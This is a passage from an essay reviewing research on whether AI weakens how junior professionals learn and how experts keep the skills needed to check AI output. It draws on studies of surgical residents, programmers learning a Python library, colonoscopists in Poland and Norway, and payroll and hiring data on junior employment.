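Beane's study is strong evidence about how the robot changed residents' work, because he watched it happen. It is weaker evidence about how many became competent, because senior surgeons judged who the high performers were and Beane's published summaries report no common test of skill. Surgical educators independently recognised the same mechanism. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) says that the robot makes surgeons less dependent on assistants, and calls for a rethink of surgical apprenticeship. Green, Mahuron and colleagues interviewed 24 robotic surgeons in 2017 and found that the teachers had mastered surgical technique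 before the robot, while their residents had to learn both together.

### What the consoles recorded later

Robotic consoles now log who is operating, so researchers no longer have to rely on impressions. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) compared residents' estimates with these logs at a community hospital programme in Cincinnati. Senior residents typically did between 51 and 75 percent of an operation, and junior residents 25 percent or less. The seniors, at least, did far more than Beane's 15 minutes.

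In the Ohio lung operations, by contrast, senior trainees did 23 percent of the work on average and juniors 2 percent, measured by the time instruments were in use. Seniors did at least half of the operation in only 6 of 42 cases. Risk probably explains much of the difference, since the most common operation in the Cincinnati study was hernia repair, which is less risky than lung surgery. Both studies were small and covered only operations with two consoles. Some of the lung study's researchers work for the research division of Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci.

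Part of what Beane saw may happen only in the early years of a new technology. *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, an Italian survey of 735 trainees and young surgeons, asked whether experienced surgeons offered adequate tutoring in robotics. Forty-six percent of those in general surgery said no, compared with 14 percent in urology, the specialty that Beane says has by far the most experience with robots. Senior surgeons may be more willing to let trainees use a machine once they are comfortable with it themselves.

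The robot did not cause all of the loss. Guo and colleagues cite research on American veterans' hospitals in which residents were the main surgeon in only 3.7 percent of chest operations in 2004 and 0.5 percent in 2019. Hospitals also worry about time, cost and published results. Lung operations in which trainees did a larger share of the work had slightly more blood loss but were not significantly longer or more expensive, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on either.

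### Which routine tasks teach?

In *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, Soundararajan, who studies work at the University of Bath, says that juniors used to learn by doing "the grunt work" that AI is now automating, but he doesn't say which parts of it taught them. Ide's economic model of apprenticeship first assumes that every routine task gives a novice equal access to the expert's knowledge. An extension of the model allows for tasks that teach nothing, which is more realistic. The resident clearing smoke at the bedside, for example, was doing necessary work but learned little about operating from it.

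Beane recounts a study that comes closer to an answer. Callen Anthony of New York University studied an investment bank where junior analysts pulled raw financial reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who used them to value companies. This saved the partners time and kept juniors from making mistakes that clients might see. One group ignored this emerging practice, and its juniors pulled the reports and then worked on the analysis with the partners.

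That group worked more slowly and made some mistakes that were hard to catch, but its juniors came to understand the whole process of valuing a company. They also discovered that the software packages people had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Nobody in the bank had learned this from pulling reports alone, and an overseer needs to know this kind of thing about her tools.

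Both groups did the same routine task, so the difference lay in what happened afterwards. Juniors seem to learn from pulling a report when they see what it is for and find out whether it was any good. The comparison is not conclusive, since the analysts who chose to work this way may have been keener or had more generous partners.

Dullness is a poor guide to which tasks AI can take over without harming how junior staff learn. Suppose a junior lawyer reads 400 leases to find those that a landlord can end if the tenant's company is sold. She learns what the clause means from the first few, and by the fiftieth the search is tedious. But she is also learning what an ordinary lease contains, and years later she will need that knowledge to notice when something is missing from one. If an AI system finds the clauses and she checks only the ones it marks, she may learn the clause just as well but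 never learn what an ordinary lease contains. Copying the 400 results into a spreadsheet is also tedious, but it probably teaches her nothing.

### The case that junior work was always an inefficient school

Most junior work was not designed to teach. Ide argues that novices cannot easily borrow against their future earnings as experts, so they give their labour in exchange for access to experts. Some junior bankers work 100 to 110 hours a week. If some of that work is what they give in return for training, their hours are a poor guide to how much work they need to do to learn, and AI might remove many of those hours without reducing what they learn. A later section covers the economics of this exchange when juniors' labour is worth less.

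Learning on the job also depends on luck, because a trainee sees whichever patients arrive that year and gets whichever supervisor is free. Beane defends learning through real work, but he said in IEEE Spectrum that traditional apprenticeship does not scale because it always needs one expert working with one learner. He also cites a 2011 Accenture survey in which about four workers in five had gained no new job skills from formal training over a five-year period. The survey shows how heavily employers rely on learning on the job, but not whether people learn well that way.

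A designed course could do better in some respects. It could give the junior lawyer 60 leases instead of 400, chosen for variety, and show her the answer to each as soon as she has committed to her own. It could also include the rare disaster that most trainees never see. Surgeons already do some of their early learning off the job. Trainees in the Ohio lung study had to pass 13 simulator modules and assist at the bedside in 10 cases before they could sit at the console. In an account from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, a resident described practice on the robot away from patients as "low stakes".

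Beane still recommends that learners struggle in real work, not simulated work. His evidence shows that the simulators of the time were inadequate on their own, chiefly because they left out complications. Designers can add complications, but it is harder to simulate a supervisor who knows the particular patient, or a client who mentions over lunch that he is selling the company. The most plausible division is to practise the basics and rare emergencies away from the job, and to learn on the job whatever depends on particular people and places, but no study described here has tested which skills belong in which setting.

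A trial could test which junior tasks build expertise. A law firm might randomly choose half of its new trainees to have an AI system search leases for them, while the other half read the leases in full. The first group should use the time saved to study selected leases with a senior lawyer, since otherwise the trial would compare practice with no practice. A year later, both groups would check unfamiliar leases without AI, including some with a clause missing. If they did equally well, the firm could stop requiring trainees to read leases in full. Researchers would then have to repeat the trial for other tasks, and test the trainees again after several years.

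Existing records are easier to study but less reliable. Console logs from robotic surgery could show whether residents who did more of a particular step later performed it better alone. But surgeons give more work to residents who are already good, so this comparison would exaggerate the value of practice unless researchers also measured residents' initial skill. *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025) set out to follow residents' skills over months and to examine the effects of fatigue and gaps between training sessions. Law, accounting and software have no equivalent of the surgical logbook, so a firm that hands its juniors' tasks to AI usually has no record of what the juniors were learning from them.

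## Does working with AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial on programmers much like the one proposed for law trainees, although it lasted about an hour instead of a year. They gave the programmers an unfamiliar task, let half of them use an AI assistant, and then tested what everyone had learned. Experiments like this measure how AI affects a skill that people are still learning. The most direct evidence on whether AI erodes skills people already have comes from doctors who examine the bowel.

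### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The 52 participants wrote Python code at least once a week, and more than half had been programming for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They were new to it, as working programmers often are to a tool their employer has just adopted.

Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see the participant's code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone could search the web. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. They then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

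The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67 percent. The gap was about three-quarters as large as the typical spread of scores within a group (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the assistant made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percent rather than 17, but the discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

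Participants with the AI assistant were not significantly faster than those without it (p = 0.391). Some spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to it. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, though, while 4 of the 26 people working without the assistant ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors as they worked, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors occur only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio works, so fixing them without help teaches the programmer how it works. This is a plausible explanation for the wider gap, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the results by type of question, so the breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall result. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for oversight, because reviewers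 of AI-written code have to find the errors in it.

The experiment has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. They were paid a flat fee, told to finish as fast as they could, and had no reason to expect to need Trio again. An employee who must maintain the code has more reason to learn, although she may be under the same pressure to hurry. The quiz also tested knowledge of one library rather than the ability to review AI-written code, and a reviewer who has forgotten how Trio works can look it up if she realises she needs to.

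Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because an agent leaves the programmer even less to do, but they did not test this.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Scores within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by what they had asked the assistant to do.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
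|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Asked the assistant repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Started with a question or two, then let the assistant write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
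| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation of it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the split in the table is only descriptive, as Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. It doesn't show that asking for explanations helps people learn. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. Relying on the assistant may have kept them from learning, or they may have relied on it because they found Trio hard. Someone who already understands similar libraries knows which conceptual questions to ask, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway.

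The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent is the average of two people. The other participants who used the assistant thoughtfully scored about the same as people who had no assistant. The table gives some reason to think that AI need not harm learning, but hardly any to think that it helps. To find out whether the pattern of use itself affects learning, researchers would have to assign it, for instance by giving some participants an assistant that explains concepts but does not write code.

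How much people think seems to matter more than how much they type. Participants who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it, but did no better on the quiz.

### When help costs something

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) influenced how much help people used by varying its price. They had 124 adults solve puzzles in which five rules fixed the order of six objects. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points earned money. Everyone worked without help at the beginning and end. In the 20 minutes between, one group could get no help, while two others could buy hints, at 0.1 points each in one group and 0.18 in the other. Each hint correctly showed where one object belonged, so the "AI" in this experiment stands for any reliable source of answers.

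People who paid the low price bought 6.67 hints on average, twice as many as those who paid the high price. With practice, the group without hints improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the high-price group by 1.66 and the low-price group by 1.32.

We would expect that order if help displaces learning, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test with a significance threshold of p < 0.10, a looser standard than usual. At the end, the three groups placed objects equally accurately, but the low-price group took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had hints.

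Wu and colleagues also measured how long each person worked on a puzzle before asking for the first hint. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more. After adjusting for this share, Wu and colleagues found that the number of hints people bought made no difference to their improvement. As with the six patterns, participants chose how long to struggle, so the more able or determined ones may have worked alone for longer.

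The researchers also used people's performance in the middle phase of the experiment to predict how they would do at the end. The predictions were too high for people who had bought hints and too low for those who had not. An employer who sees only overseers' AI-assisted work is likely to make the same mistake about who can work without AI.

### Eight years of programming practice

These experiments lasted about an hour, but a profession takes years to learn. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to the end of 2025. The site could not show who was using AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it. Someone who gets solutions from a chatbot tends to solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections.

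Yao then compared users who had appeared in the finals of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, with users who had no link to either. Both finals take place in person, under supervision and without AI. Among the ordinary users, those with stronger traces of AI use after ChatGPT's release improved less. Each one-standard-deviation increase in these traces was associated with about 18 fewer rating points gained, or roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among the finalists, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

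Within ICPC, the association was in the opposite direction. Among people who took up competitive programming after AI coding tools appeared, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to be on teams that scored higher in the AI-free final (p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance).

Yao proposes that people use AI either in place of practice or alongside it. The open website has both kinds of user, but qualifying rounds that prohibit AI keep out those who never practised. People may also practise differently because they know they will face an AI-free contest. The data fit both explanations, so AI-free tests may only help employers choose overseers who have practised, or they may also help produce overseers by changing how people practise.

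The measure of AI use is the weakest part of the study. Programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt when they improve or choose easier problems. Yao tests whether the traces merely reflect skill, but concedes that the shift in practice did not closely match the timing of the GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT release. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some of the ratings may reflect AI use. The 6 percent effect is modest, and far smaller than the gap in the Trio quiz.

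### AI that teaches

Some studies have found that people do better on their own after working with AI. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in class. Tests right after each lesson suggested that students learned about twice as much from the tutor as from the class. The researchers had instructed the tutor to lead students through a problem one step at a time without giving away the whole solution.

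In a high-school mathematics trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025, summarised by Yao) compared an ordinary chatbot with an AI tutor that gave hints. Students with a standard ChatGPT interface got grades 48 percent higher in practice sessions than students who practised without AI, but 17 percent lower in exams without AI. The hints prevented this harm, but students with the tutor did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI, even though they had also done better in practice.

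Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. According to research that Yao cites, training with a chess computer raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer served as the opponent, and the player still had to find every move.

In most of these cases the learner still did the work that builds the skill. The physics students solved the problems and the chess players chose the moves, whereas a student who copies ChatGPT's answer skips that work. The choice of comparison also matters, because a tutor may be better than a lecture but no better than an hour of solving problems alone.

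The design of the tool is only part of the explanation. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which practising patent lawyers drafted with the same kind of AI help. When they later worked without it, the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. The juniors were no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues, who ran the experiment, think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If that is right, a firm that checked only its juniors' average performance could see no change and miss the ones who were falling behind.

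Call-centre workers seem to have learned from an AI assistant that was not designed to teach them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The assistant suggested replies during chats, so workers may have learned from repeatedly seeing good answers. The outage figures do not show whether they also got better at spotting wrong suggestions.

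### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a good measure for studying deskilling because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers and clinics can calculate it from their records.

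Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the system was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

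The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is quite uncertain. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The main difficulty is that other things besides AI changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of about the same length. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier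 doctors may have been more tired or had less time. A doctor in a hurry might withdraw the camera faster and see less, but the study had no data on withdrawal times. *Augmentation or erosion*, the review of clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest falls. At one, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7 percent. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one.

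Another result in the paper points towards a general change in the clinics. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the AI switched on and 22.4 percent without it. Before the clinics had AI, the rate was 28.4 percent, though the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had already come to depend on it. But the figures would look much the same if the busier schedule had lowered detection in all examinations and the AI had made up part of the loss.

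### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if AI caused the whole fall, it probably did not do so by making the doctors less skilled. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and thought a change of habits more likely. Disuse is also a poor explanation, because the doctors performed almost as many colonoscopies without AI as before. The AI was off in 648 of the 1,382 examinations after its introduction, or 47 percent, but the total number of examinations had risen greatly.

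Doctors who are used to AI marking growths with a box on the screen may search less actively when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which doctors who over-rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was in use. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading that they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may turn their attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about what they find. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

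The distinction matters for oversight because lost attention should be much easier to restore than lost skill, though it makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

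| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did not find polyps significantly more often with the AI, or significantly less often after it was turned off. Three of the six found polyps more often at the end than at the beginning, and three less often. The inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on. Their unadjusted detection rate stayed somewhat above its starting level afterwards, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment for such differences, the doctors found polyps about as often as they had before using the AI.

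This is reassuring, but it does not clearly contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI affects attention rather than skill, the effect could well disappear once doctors stop using it. Counting only larger polyps may also have hidden a loss, since a less attentive doctor is more likely to miss small polyps than large ones.

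The Norwegian result is also imprecise for a study of 5,013 colonoscopies. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes both a small improvement and a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is more comparable to the Polish one because it examined colonoscopies with and without AI over the same three years. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. That improvement could hide a small loss, but it is unlikely to hide a loss of 6 points in three months.

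A lasting effect seems most likely in trainees, but there is little evidence about them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

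The Polish finding looks more like an early warning than an established fact. *Augmentation or erosion* searched the medical literature for direct evidence of deskilling after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. A convincing test would randomly assign whole clinics to get the AI now or a year later and compare their detection rates without AI over the same months, so that a change in workload, such as a busy winter, would affect both groups.

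### The accountants who forgot

Three months may be too short for deskilling in the strict sense. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a much slower case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). An accounting firm had relied for years on software to handle its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose falling value accountants must calculate and record. The software was rule-based, not AI in today's sense. When the firm stopped using it, staff found they no longer properly understood work they were still responsible for.

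According to the study, the software's reliability led accountants to pay less attention to what it was doing, stop keeping up their own knowledge and check its results less carefully. They came to depend on the software more as they understood less. Neither the staff nor their managers noticed, because the accounts were still correct.

This case covers only one firm, and the researchers reconstructed events from interviews instead of testing anyone's skill before and after. Some of the staff may never have had the skill, which would make this a case of never-skilling as well as deskilling. But unlike the colonoscopy studies, it involves years of real disuse, because the accountants did not spend half their days doing the calculations by hand.

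It also shows why asking people whether they have lost a skill is unreliable. An accountant who never has to do the calculation has no occasion to discover that she can no longer do it. The puzzle solvers were in a similar position, because their performance with assistance made them seem more capable than they were alone.

### How fast skills fade and how fast they return

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled results from 53 articles to measure how much skill people lose when they don't use what they learned. They found almost no loss immediately after training, but an average loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. A typical person then performed worse than about 92 percent of trainees had at the end of training. Skill at mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy faded faster than skill at physical tasks and tasks requiring speed. Pilots' manual skills,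 which a later section covers, are therefore an imperfect guide to how a contract or code reviewer's skills fade.

Those figures probably exaggerate the danger to experienced professionals. Much of this research concerns people who had only just learned a task, and people retain more of what they have learned thoroughly. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick published tests of people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier and had hardly used it since. They forgot a lot in the first three to six years, but what they still knew after that stayed nearly constant for decades. Those who had reached a higher level at school still knew more.

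If professional knowledge behaves similarly, a lawyer who drafted contracts for 20 years before AI took over the drafting will lose some of what she knew, then keep the rest for a long time. A lawyer who drafted them for one year will have much less to keep. Two reviewers who were equally good at checking an AI system's drafts when they stopped drafting could therefore later differ widely in how well they check them.

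Skills also come back faster than they first formed. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and later relearning them. Relearning a list after a day took him about a third less time than first learning it, and after a month about a fifth less. Memorising syllables is very different from learning contract law, and a subject someone understands should be easier to recover than a meaningless list. Still, the result supports the Anthropic engineer who said his fading skills could come back if he needed them.

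A reviewer needs the skill when the faulty code arrives, even if he could relearn it quickly. And only people who once had the skill can do that. A junior who has always delegated the work has to learn it from the beginning.

The retention studies compare people who practise with people who stop, but most overseers now fall between the two. A programmer who works with AI, for example, reads code all day and writes only a little. Reading may preserve some skills. In the Trio experiment, the AI group lagged least on questions about reading code, which they had done throughout, and most on questions about debugging, which they had done little of because of the assistant. If the same holds over years, reviewers of AI-written code will still follow what it does but will get worse at working out why it fails.

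## Are junior jobs shrinking, and is AI the cause?

Most of the programmers, lawyers and doctors in those studies already worked in their field. Since about 2022, beginners have found it harder to get hired for many office jobs whose tasks AI can do. Several large datasets from the United States and Britain show employers hiring fewer juniors, though the size of the drop varies among them. AI's share of the decline is harder to determine, because remote work spread through largely the same jobs a couple of years before ChatGPT came out.

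### The gap in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records from firms that use ADP, a large American payroll company. Their sample runs to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up.

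Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones.

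Experienced workers show no comparable gap. If demand for an occupation's services had simply collapsed, its 45-year-olds should have been affected too. The gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Departures of young staff fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs.

The kind of AI use also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where handing tasks over was common, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use. It didn't clearly fall where people mostly worked with Claude. A general downturn in office work would not obviously produce that pattern.

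The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment growth differed by only 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths, which could be due to chance. The payroll sample, which contains few small firms, shows a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. Many programmers, lawyers and accountants work in those sectors, so the payroll figures are probably a better guide to the professions that supply overseers than to young workers in general.

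### Comparing juniors and seniors in the same firm

An exposure rating estimates what AI could do in a job, not whether the employer uses it. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) identified firms using generative AI by whether they had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build the technology into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms had posted such an ad. The study used LinkedIn résumés to count the junior and senior people each firm employed.

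Junior employment at the adopting firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023, while senior employment kept rising as before. Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which should remove the effect of events that hurt both groups equally, such as the loss of a big customer. They again found a fall of about 9 percent.

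The comparison can't control for a factor that particularly hurts juniors and is more common at firms that adopt AI. Remote work could be such a factor, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. But junior employment at adopting firms did not differ significantly from that at other firms in the eight quarters before the adopters first advertised for an integrator, which counts against a slow decline already under way.

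Government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker compared industries within American states by their exposure to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

Bouke Klein Teeselink used job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 to study British firms whose staff do work that is highly exposed to AI. According to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), these firms cut total employment by 4.5 percent on average and junior positions by 5.8 percent. Exposed occupations also became more likely to offer remote work, so these figures may combine the effects of AI and remote work.

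Not every study finds an effect. Danish researchers linked surveys of who used AI to official employment records and found little change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. But that result is for workers in general, and the American payroll data also show little change for that group.

### What else set these jobs apart

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how these adjustments affected the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations.

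| Adjusted for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (could be chance) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers might be avoiding recent graduates because they are less well prepared. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If employers need fewer graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They therefore give a range of roughly 9 to 18 points, and they cannot tell from their data where in that range the effect falls.

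Education can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates. Among these, the jobs most exposed to AI shrank while the least exposed grew, and the difference extends to workers aged up to 30.

### The case for remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the strongest case against blaming AI. It analyses 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires ended up roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Senior hiring rose, but the number of junior hires also fell, by 12 to 26 percent depending on the country.

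The occupations that AI could change most are largely the ones people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations on both measures, the rankings had a 0.77 correlation. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that looks only at AI exposure will therefore include some of the effect of remote work in its estimate of AI's effect.

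The remote-work and AI measures each predicted the fall in junior hiring about equally well on their own. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same analysis, the remote-work effect hardly changed, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that by 2025 the junior share of new hires had fallen about five percentage points more for financial analysts than for carpenters, who can rarely work from home, with senior hires taking their place.

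Remote work can look like the better explanation in a regression merely because researchers measure it more accurately. Lambert and Schindler took their remote-work measure from real advertisements, while the AI measure is a language model's rating of tasks. Their simulations suggest that the AI ratings would have to be implausibly inaccurate for measurement error to explain their result. They also compared similar firms and found that those offering remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. They had no equally good record of which firms had adopted AI, so they couldn't run the same test for AI.

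Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring because juniors need supervision, which takes more of a senior colleague's time at a distance, and they learn more slowly without it. Part of the evidence is that young software engineers got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues. Remote work may therefore harm the supply of overseers, both because firms hire fewer juniors and because the juniors they do hire learn less.

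Brynjolfsson and colleagues are not persuaded that remote work explains their result. They followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler use mostly LinkedIn résumés, and nobody has established why the two studies disagree.

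The two explanations are also compatible. The Harvard economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate routine tasks that a machine could more easily take over. A firm that already sends its junior analyst written instructions and gets a spreadsheet back can send the same instructions to an AI system.

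### Interest rates, over-hiring and the calendar

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and a firm that wants to save money can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. Economists at Google attributed the findings in the first version of the payroll study to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026).

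Adjusting for interest rates leaves the payroll gap almost unchanged, as the table shows. This test is weaker than it looks, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Tucker estimates that monetary policy accounts for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

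The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) describes how technology companies hired heavily in the early 2020s and how their employment has since softened. Some of the fall in junior jobs could therefore be a correction. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, and over-hiring during the pandemic does not explain them. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms.

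The AI explanation also has a timing problem. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Deming says that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Employ America points out that only 3.7 percent of American firms said in a September 2023 Census Bureau survey that they used AI. Few employers could have replaced juniors with AI by then.

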